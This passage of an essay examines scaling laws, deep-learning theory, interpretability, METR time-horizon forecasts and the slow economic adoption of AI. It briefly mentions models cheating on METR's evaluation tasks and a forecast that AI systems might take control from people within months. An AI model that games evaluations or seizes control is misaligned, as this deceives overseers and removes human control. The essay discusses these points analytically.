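The two sets of coefficients give similar totals, but they differ on how much further Chinchilla's loss could fall. Unlimited size and data could reduce it by another 0.25 with the 2022 values, but by only 0.16 with the 2024 values. Curves that agree closely over the measured range can separate beyond it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula directly by fitting it to smaller training runs and using it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. The paper was proposing a rival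 formula, but nobody has a derivation of the 2022 one that would show how far to trust it.

Theory contributed the general shape of the formula and a guess at the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues cite mathematical results that suggest values near 1/2. If β were 1/2, a developer could halve the loss due to limited data by using four times as much text. At 0.28 it takes about 12 times as much, and at the re-estimated 0.3658 between six and seven times. A company could get the exponent it needed for its budget only by measurement, as Steinmetz did when he fitted his exponent for magnetic losses.

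Even with a perfect formula for the loss, developers would still have to decide what to build. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### What the average conceals

A model's average loss is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular task. Suppose that one token in every thousand of some text is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a model raises the probability it gives to the right answers from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, it goes from almost never solving the problems to usually solving them. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045, which could also result from slightly better predictions of where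 commas go.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the test's 57 subjects and tied in two. It did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the college mathematics test has only 100 questions and Gopher led by five questions. But the developers could not have used the formula to predict which subjects would improve or by how much.

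Developers can thus use a scaling law to calculate something about a model that nobody has trained, which makes it more than a record of trials. It is still not a predictive theory of language models, because it does not predict the quantity that matters most to their users.

### The case that a theory is coming

Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers mostly at American universities, argue that a proper theory is now emerging. They call it *learning mechanics* and compare it with the branches of physics that describe the overall behaviour of many interacting particles. They offer five lines of evidence:

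- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If one removes the nonlinear steps from a network, for example, one can calculate the order in which it learns, with the strongest patterns in the data coming first.
- Networks become simpler to analyse as they approach infinite size, as a gas does when one stops following individual molecules.
- Simple formulas, including scaling laws, describe some important measurements of real networks.
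- Theorists can work out how some of the settings that engineers choose before training affect the result, and how to adjust them.
- Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause, although the amount of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

One of the simple formulas concerns the *learning rate*, η, which controls how far training moves the parameters at each step. Near the bottom of a valley in the error, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where s is the valley's curvature. If s is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and lands farther up the opposite side. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when training uses all the data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays close to it. Theorists can now explain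 that the rise stops there because overshooting pushes the network towards flatter ground, but they do not yet know why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

The most practical results are about transferring settings from small models to large ones. Engineers have to choose a learning rate before training starts. They can try dozens of values on a small model, but a large one may be too expensive to train more than once. With the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model can ruin the training of a large one.

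The reason lies in how a neuron adds up its inputs. Common training methods change each of its n weights by roughly η at every step. The changes are coordinated, so their effects tend to add up rather than cancel. If the inputs are of ordinary size, then

change in the neuron's total ≈ n × η

A network 4,096 neurons wide is 16 times as wide as one with 256, so the same learning rate moves each neuron's total about 16 times as far. Dividing the learning rate by 16 keeps the movement the same, so if 0.004 works best in the narrow network, engineers should try 0.00025 in the wide one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a full set of such rules in 2021 by asking which choices would let an infinitely wide network keep learning new internal features and stop its numbers from growing without limit.

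*Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a trial of these rules on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers searched for good settings on a model only 256 neurons wide, then used them to train the large one. Their first attempts often failed because training became unstable, but the final version did better than the original GPT-3 of that size, and the search added only about 7 per cent to the computation needed for training. Here the theory came first, and engineers used it to choose settings for a model they had not yet trained.

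However, the rules may not work entirely for the reason their inventors gave. During training, engineers usually also shrink every weight slightly at each step, a practice called *weight decay*. In the common version, the shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate, so dividing the rate by 16 also divides the shrinkage by 16. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that learning rates transferred well in longer runs only when the shrinkage did not change with the rate, and argues that this is central to the method's success. If so, engineers have been using a method that works without fully understanding why, as people did when they drained swamps to get rid of bad air. Simon and colleagues also accept that the theory of infinitely wide networks does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

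They acknowledge that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that engineers found most of their training methods by trial and error. No theory can reliably predict a scaling law's exponents from the data and the network's design. Nor does anyone have a good theory of the patterns in ordinary text and images, which networks need in order to learn. The evidence supports the group's claim that useful pieces of theory exist, but their claim that the pieces will join into one theory is a forecast. Their best argument for it is that researchers can measure every number in a network and repeat small experiments cheaply.

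### Whether the valuable part can be explained

Cheng argues that the most useful abilities of language models can never be fully explained. He compares the models with *expert systems*, programs popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. If human-readable rules could describe a language model's behaviour for every input, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so the rules could not describe everything the model does. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules cannot describe.

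The history of expert systems does not support so general a conclusion, because it shows only that the rules people managed to write from interviews were weaker than language models. A language model is itself a long list of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and this list reproduces the model's behaviour exactly. Anyone who knows arithmetic can read each line, but the list is far too long to understand, so it is useless as an explanation. The argument therefore has to be limited to rules short enough to understand. Plausibly, no such set of rules could match a language model on every input, and Cheng cites a mathematical result that points the same way.

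But that would not mean everything valuable lies outside the rules. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have traced how one of those models plans ahead for a rhyme when it writes poetry. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents this as an early success of *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Expert systems were never much good at verse, so Cheng would count this ability as valuable, and it is no less valuable now that researchers have explained part of it.

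Cheng also gives a deeper reason for expecting failure: words and rules are separate units, so they cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and all depend on one another. In an ancient Chinese story, a butcher called Cook Ding cuts up an ox perfectly but could never write down how. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut. Yet physicists describe the planets, which all pull on one another continuously, with a few short equations. A computer also stores a network's parameters as separate numbers with a limited number of digits. Cook Ding's skill may well be impossible to put into a manual, but not just because it involves continuous quantities.

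The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because their standards for an explanation differ. Engineers can use thermodynamics without knowing the path of every molecule in a cylinder. Simon and colleagues want a similar theory, one that predicts totals and averages. They could succeed even if nobody ever wrote down rules for everything a language model does. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are worth having.

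The two papers do disagree about whether theory will catch up. Cheng thinks that practice may stay ahead of it permanently, and cites Watt's engine and Edison's search for a filament. Neither is a good example, because physicists eventually explained the steam engine, and Edison had calculated the resistance he wanted before he began testing materials. Cheng also mentions farming, which is a better example. Farmers improved crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and biologists still cannot calculate from a plant's genes everything it will do in a field.

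### Amodei's claim that such ignorance is new

In the same essay, published in 2025, Amodei called the AI industry's lack of understanding of its products "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Taken literally, this is wrong. Mine owners bought steam engines long before thermodynamics existed, and surgeons still rely on anaesthetics that nobody can fully explain. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive.

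A narrower version of the claim is more defensible. Newcomen and his customers knew what every part of the engine was for but lacked a law of nature to explain it. The makers of a language model, by contrast, know all the arithmetic but not what most of the numbers are for. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million *features*, or patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion. Anaesthetics differ from both because the drugs are simple and the part not understood is the patient's brain, which nobody designed.

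Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In a footnote, Amodei concedes that people understand many systems only in principle, including economies and the development of the brain, but most of his examples are not technologies. A bred crop is a technology, and breeding is probably the closest precedent for AI. A plant breeder chooses the parents and the conditions and keeps the plants that do best, without needing to know how they work inside.

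AI still differs from a crop or a steam engine in how many different things it does. A pumping engine had one job, and a single number, its duty, measured how well it did that job. A language model can attempt almost anything people can put into words, so its makers cannot list all its abilities, let alone test them. Users regularly find abilities and faults its makers did not know about.

Engineers have also been able to enlarge AI systems to an unusual degree without a theory. Cheng quotes Anthropic's interpretability team, who compare their position to understanding aviation as the Wright brothers did while routinely flying Boeing 747s. Designers needed theory to get to the 747 because they could not simply enlarge the Wrights' aeroplane. A wing's weight grows faster than its area, and air behaves differently at higher speeds. Developers have, however, made neural networks many thousands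 of times larger, and the average error has kept falling along a fairly smooth curve, so companies have had less reason to wait for an explanation.

On the other hand, AI is much easier to study than most earlier technologies. Researchers can copy a network, change one number, run it again and record everything that happens inside. Cornish engineers could not do this with steam engines, nor can anaesthetists do it with patients. In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years researchers could reliably use interpretability to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He was less sure that this would happen before the models became too powerful to use safely without it.

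## Forecasting AI capabilities without a theory of them

Fermi's group predicted, to within a layer or two, how large the Chicago pile had to be to sustain a chain reaction. No AI developer can predict as precisely what a new language model will be able to do. Scaling laws help predict the model's average error, but nobody has a theory that connects that error to particular abilities.

OpenAI has published the average error of its models after *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The two scores may not be exactly comparable, because OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) writes that the longest programming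 tasks GPT-4 could handle take a person about 4 minutes, and his figures imply about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training. But the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky seems right that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error.

Forecasters therefore extend measured trends or ask experts.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known trend in AI capabilities. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the answers.

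METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve of this form:

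success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The curve fits both figures if h is 4 hours and s is 1, so the model's 50 per cent horizon is 4 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 1 hour.

A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 4 hours, though models usually work much faster. The model has about an even chance of success across such tasks as a group, but its chance on each one varies. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of capable newcomers, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

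### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed to get there is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.38

The wait depends on how long each doubling takes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days using models released since 2024, and about 196 days using the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates were about four months.

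| Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9.9 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | about May 2027 |
| 196 days | 21.8 months | January 2028 |

Forecasters have no theory for choosing which row to use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of software companies, extends the trend to the same 167 hours and describes such dates as an extrapolation that holds only if the trend continues.

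METR has since tested models on longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from a 40-hour week to a working month would take 2.06 doublings, or about 7.4 months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach month-long tasks around April 2027, close to the middle row of the table. But the top of METR's scale is less certain, because METR estimated how long the longest new tasks would take people.

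### Errors in the level and in the rate

A forecaster can be wrong about the current horizon or the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 makes the forecast date a year later.

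The uncertainty is much larger for a single model. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper figure is 3.7 doublings above the lower one, which is more than the gap between 16 hours and a working month. It would be unwise to infer an acceleration from one such result.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times used to calculate the doubling time come from a small and biased sample. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced one such bias by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, its times for those tasks are too short and the true trend is steeper.

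The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's models went from 4 minutes to 40 between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024. Difficulty barely rises across most of that range, so the trend exaggerates progress in those years. It should not exaggerate later growth in the same way, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

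### Reliability and real work

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar. Few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR can't measure a 99 per cent horizon, because that would take a great many short tasks, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result.

Toby Ord proposes a way to calculate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves with each additional h of task length:

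success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

The 80 per cent horizon is about 0.32 of h, and the 99 per cent horizon is about 0.0145 of h. If h is 16 hours, these horizons are 5.2 hours and 14 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours as the measured 80 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, so the 5.2-hour prediction is roughly right. This is a small piece of predictive theory, but it does not predict how h will change.

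Naam mainly objects that METR's tasks are too tidy. He estimates from companies' own records that AI completes 80 per cent of real research tasks only up to a length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's trend gave figures 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google. He also says the gap is widening.

That last claim depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of the two ranges, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80 per cent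 horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80 per cent figures lie far outside the range those points cover. Still, the agents seem to have improved quickly at long tasks they usually failed, but become dependable on short ones only slowly.

### How forecasts have fared

Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought the horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025. It did not, although it was doubling about every 135 days, faster than before.

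More recent errors have mostly been underestimates. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year. She soon wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. According to AI Productivity, a website that summarised her argument, she now expected more than 100 hours and thought the idea of a time horizon would start to break down at that length. METR's November figure of about a working week lies between her two forecasts.

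Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the cause is open to dispute, since Naam cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. A forecaster who attributes the acceleration to spending would expect it to end when budgets stop growing, while one who attributes it to AI might expect it to continue.

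Panels of experts have not done better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists put the probability at about 9 per cent, and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, put it at about 2 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

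A low score on a difficult test can give little warning of a rapid rise. In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in between after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

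In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September. Progress looks steadier if one converts the scores to odds of success:

0.005 → 0.43 → 1.68

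The odds rose 86-fold in four months and then nearly fourfold in six weeks, roughly tripling each month in both periods. But a forecaster in March had only one score, which was close to zero, and could not have estimated the growth rate from it.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, using software OpenAI designed to manage what the model kept in its working memory. Much of what had looked like a limit on the model's reasoning was a limit on what it kept in memory. That supports Marcus's view that tools around the models have contributed a great deal to recent progress, although it gives less support to the view that progress will be slow.

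A steady trend on one test may not help predict progress on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 could have anticipated the rapid rise in reading comprehension scores after 2016. Time horizons put many tasks on one scale to avoid this problem, but they do so only for tasks like those METR has tried.

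Forecasts of human-level AI therefore differ widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Its definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and thought AI systems might take control from people within 6 to 12 months. These are different events, and AI could become dangerous before it was better than people at every job, but definitions alone can't account for a gap of more than two decades.

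### The argument that an idea is missing

Extrapolation would not help forecast human-level AI if reaching it required an idea that nobody has had yet. Yann LeCun, who developed the cheque-reading network of the 1990s, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice because she already understands how objects move. He wants machines to learn how objects move by watching the world and predicting the outline of what will happen instead of every detail, and to use those predictions for planning.

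LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has an independent chance e of ruining the answer, the chance that none of n tokens ruins it is (1 − e)^n. With an e of 0.001 and 10,000 tokens, the model would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula is right if mistakes are permanent, but models now complete tasks that require far more than 10,000 tokens because they can test and correct their work. LeCun's argument about the physical world doesn't depend on this formula.

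Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, makes a different case in *Foom & Doom* (2025). People created science and industry with nobody to copy, using brains that evolved long before either existed, whereas language models learn mainly from what people have already worked out. Byrnes thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning method, which researchers could program once they understood it. He expects the program to need modest computing power, and he guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from one far more capable than people.

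If Byrnes is right, AI would become theory-first, with an understanding of the cortex leading to the machine. The missing idea could also be more like Watt's separate condenser, which came before any theory of engines. Either kind of idea would be hard to date in advance, just as nobody could have used the fuel efficiency of Smeaton's engines to calculate when someone would think of a separate condenser.

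### Precedents for trends and for ideas

Trends have sometimes lasted without a theory to explain them. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The growth continued for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, but in 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to one doubling every two years. Over a decade, that change reduces the predicted increase from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

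Cornish steam engines show the risk of extrapolating a trend without knowing its limit. Between 1813 and 1835, the best engines' duty, or work done per unit of coal, doubled about every 12 years. At that rate, the best engine would have passed the theoretical limit for steam at 50 pounds per square inch in about 1854, but progress had slowed by then. AI forecasters, like engineers before thermodynamics, cannot calculate where a limit lies, and they do not know whether time horizons have one.

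The record also supports the claim that nobody can predict by extrapolation when an idea will come. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of power from atoms as "moonshine", five years before the discovery of fission. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. But ideas do not come entirely at random. Whittle and von Ohain came up with the jet engine independently within a few years of each other, which suggests that the necessary knowledge had become available. A forecaster could watch for similar signs in neuroscience, but would still have to guess how much knowledge is enough.

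This uncertainty means that human-level AI could be near or far away. People often infer that it must be far away because an idea is missing, but someone might have that idea next year, and a forecaster who cannot predict when it will come has no grounds for ruling that out.

Once the idea exists, a working technology could follow quickly, as with fission, or take very long, as with fusion power. Byrnes's case for a short delay is stronger than the range of historical delays implies. The design that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 dated from the 1980s and had been held back largely by a lack of data and fast processors, both of which are now plentiful. GPT-3 came only three years after the transformer was published. A new learning method that ran on existing computers would not require its own factories or special materials like the purified graphite used in early reactors.

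Both of these are successes, however. Fusion researchers also had a sound theory of the central process, and turbulence still surprised them. Researchers who understood how the cortex learns might find that it needs another part of the brain, or years of experience, before it does anything remarkable. A wait of a few years seems more likely than several decades, but the figure of 30 person-years is a guess, because nobody knows how the machine would be designed.

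### Evidence that would favour each view

Work that needs judgement is a better test than more programming problems, because developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a program can check its answers. METR has begun to measure such work by asking models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on the institute's own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

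LeCun and Byrnes would expect these results, but one round of low scores is weak evidence. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 would have looked just as discouraging. For stronger evidence, METR would need to give the same tasks to several generations of models. At a doubling every 3.6 months, horizons on checkable tasks grow about tenfold in a year. If models still designed no useful tests after such a year, the case for a missing idea would be much stronger. Steady improvement in their designs, even from a very low start, would give more reason to extend the trend.

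A small system that learned an unfamiliar job from a few hours of experience, and did it better than far larger language models, would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view. Forecasters could test the trend by publishing predictions for tasks that nobody had used in fitting it, then checking whether later models matched them. But if language models are speeding up AI research, they may help someone find the missing idea, and the date of that discovery would then depend partly on the trend the idea was supposed to replace.

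## From AI capability to everyday use

AI models' time horizons were doubling every four months, so they roughly quadrupled between November 2025 and July 2026. Over the same eight months, the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they used AI rose only from 18 to 22 per cent. Both sides of the debate accept that AI is changing the economy more slowly than its test results might suggest, but they disagree about why. Some think people and organisations always need decades to make good use of a powerful technology. Others think the models still cannot do most of the work that employers pay for.

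### Four stages between a model and the economy

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to have large effects too, but over decades. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

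*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from AI capability to everyday use into four stages. In *invention*, researchers develop new methods and abilities. In *product innovation*, companies turn these into usable products. In *adoption*, individuals learn to use them, and in *adaptation*, organisations, laws and habits change in response. The table draws on a talk of the same title by Narayanan.

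| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Test scores | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Product innovation | AI code editor | Trials comparing people with and without the product | An able model may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

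A good result at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that the easier a task is to turn into a test, the less it tends to resemble professional work, which depends heavily on context.

Radiology is Narayanan's main example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says nobody has explained this by identifying an ability in which radiologists beat AI, and suggests a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. However, most AI products for radiology do one narrow thing, such as finding a particular kind of abnormality, so a critic could reply that no AI system can yet do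 the whole job.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to come slowly even if models keep improving rapidly, because a better model cannot remove obstacles that lie outside it. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems the delay causes. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument even to AI that improves its own design, but admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

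### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot, expects an even longer wait. People make bad predictions, according to Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, because they confuse processes that run at different speeds:

- A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
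- Hype can spread in months. San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, and soon almost every AI advertisement on them was for agents.
- Software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware takes longer.
- A technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy.

Once a laboratory technique works, researchers often improve it every six months or so, and observers mistake that pace for the pace of the whole process from laboratory to everyday use. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich, and first rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo cars in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

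Counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the third figure gives a date of about 2042 and the fourth a date after 2072. The fourth figure is the weakest, because Brooks includes shipping containers among the technologies that needed over 50 years. The first modern container ship sailed in 1956, and by 1980 containers were carrying much of the trade between rich countries. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always imagine their own time is special. In Comin and Hobijn's data, however, newer technologies have generally reached countries sooner, which supports the reader.

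### The argument from skilled newcomers

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) dismisses the idea of slow adoption as "cope", a comforting excuse, and argues that companies outside programming get little value from AI because the models lack the necessary abilities. He borrows Steven Byrnes's argument that experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy almost at once, without employers rebuilding their factories for them. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself.

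Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said she had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this missed the point, because the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, and tomorrow she'll have another small task just as specific to that lab. Nobody would pay to train a separate model for each task, whereas a human assistant would learn them all from a few remarks. AI companies spend heavily on teaching models to use web browsers and Excel, which Patel takes as a sign that the companies don't expect models to pick up such skills on their own.

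Patel and Byrnes argue that a future AI would spread quickly if it could do everything a skilled newcomer can. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) describes AI that could found companies, do research and learn new skills as ambitious adults do, and says that such AI does not exist yet.

The experience of real immigrants only partly supports this. Between 1990 and 1994, immigration from the former Soviet Union raised Israel's population by about 12 per cent, and the newcomers were unusually well educated. Rachel Friedberg studied them in *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (2001). Most found work fairly soon, but many engineers and doctors started in much less skilled jobs. One reason was language, which would not hold back an AI. Doctors also needed a local licence, which a hospital cannot waive however good the doctor is. Immigrants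 also benefit from contracts, courts and management methods that already suit human workers, whereas nobody has settled who is liable when an AI agent signs a bad contract.

Patel also underrates the work of building products. Programmers got far more from language models once companies built software that let a model read a whole project, edit files and run tests. Someone who tried the same model only in a chat window might have concluded it was too weak for serious programming. Models may be similarly underused in other fields where nobody has yet built such tools.

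### What each view predicts

Slow adoption so far cannot settle the argument, because both sides predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it from any technology, and Patel expects it from models that cannot learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their central claim as almost a tautology, which makes the argument harder to settle. But the two views imply different things about what happens next.

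Suppose a company releases a model that is much better at learning unfamiliar work. Patel and Byrnes would expect existing firms to buy a lot of it within months, without reorganising first. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect adoption to continue at about the same pace as before, and Brooks would expect his 50-year figure to hold.

Researchers could also compare firms that use the same model. If the model's ability is the obstacle, all the firms should see similarly modest gains. If the obstacle is how firms organise work, the few that have redesigned theirs should gain much more than the rest, as American factories did when they gave every machine its own motor.

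A third test is to imagine that models stopped improving. Patel's view implies that the economic effect would soon level off, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies that it would keep growing for years as people learned what the models were good for. Dario Amodei agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. In February 2026 he said that even with AI frozen at its current level, "the economic impact could be much greater than it is", according to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). He blamed operational friction, uncertain regulation and institutional inertia in the companies buying AI. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called adoption "surprisingly slow". Both men know their customers well, but they also sell models, which gives them a reason to blame the customer's organisation rather than the product.

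### Users, hours and money

People have taken up chatbots quickly. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these were curious early users, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. Growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users. A ministerial speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) cites estimates of 800 million to one billion weekly users for all language models. Brooks's figure of 20 years for software to reach mass adoption looks far too long if adoption means using the product at all.

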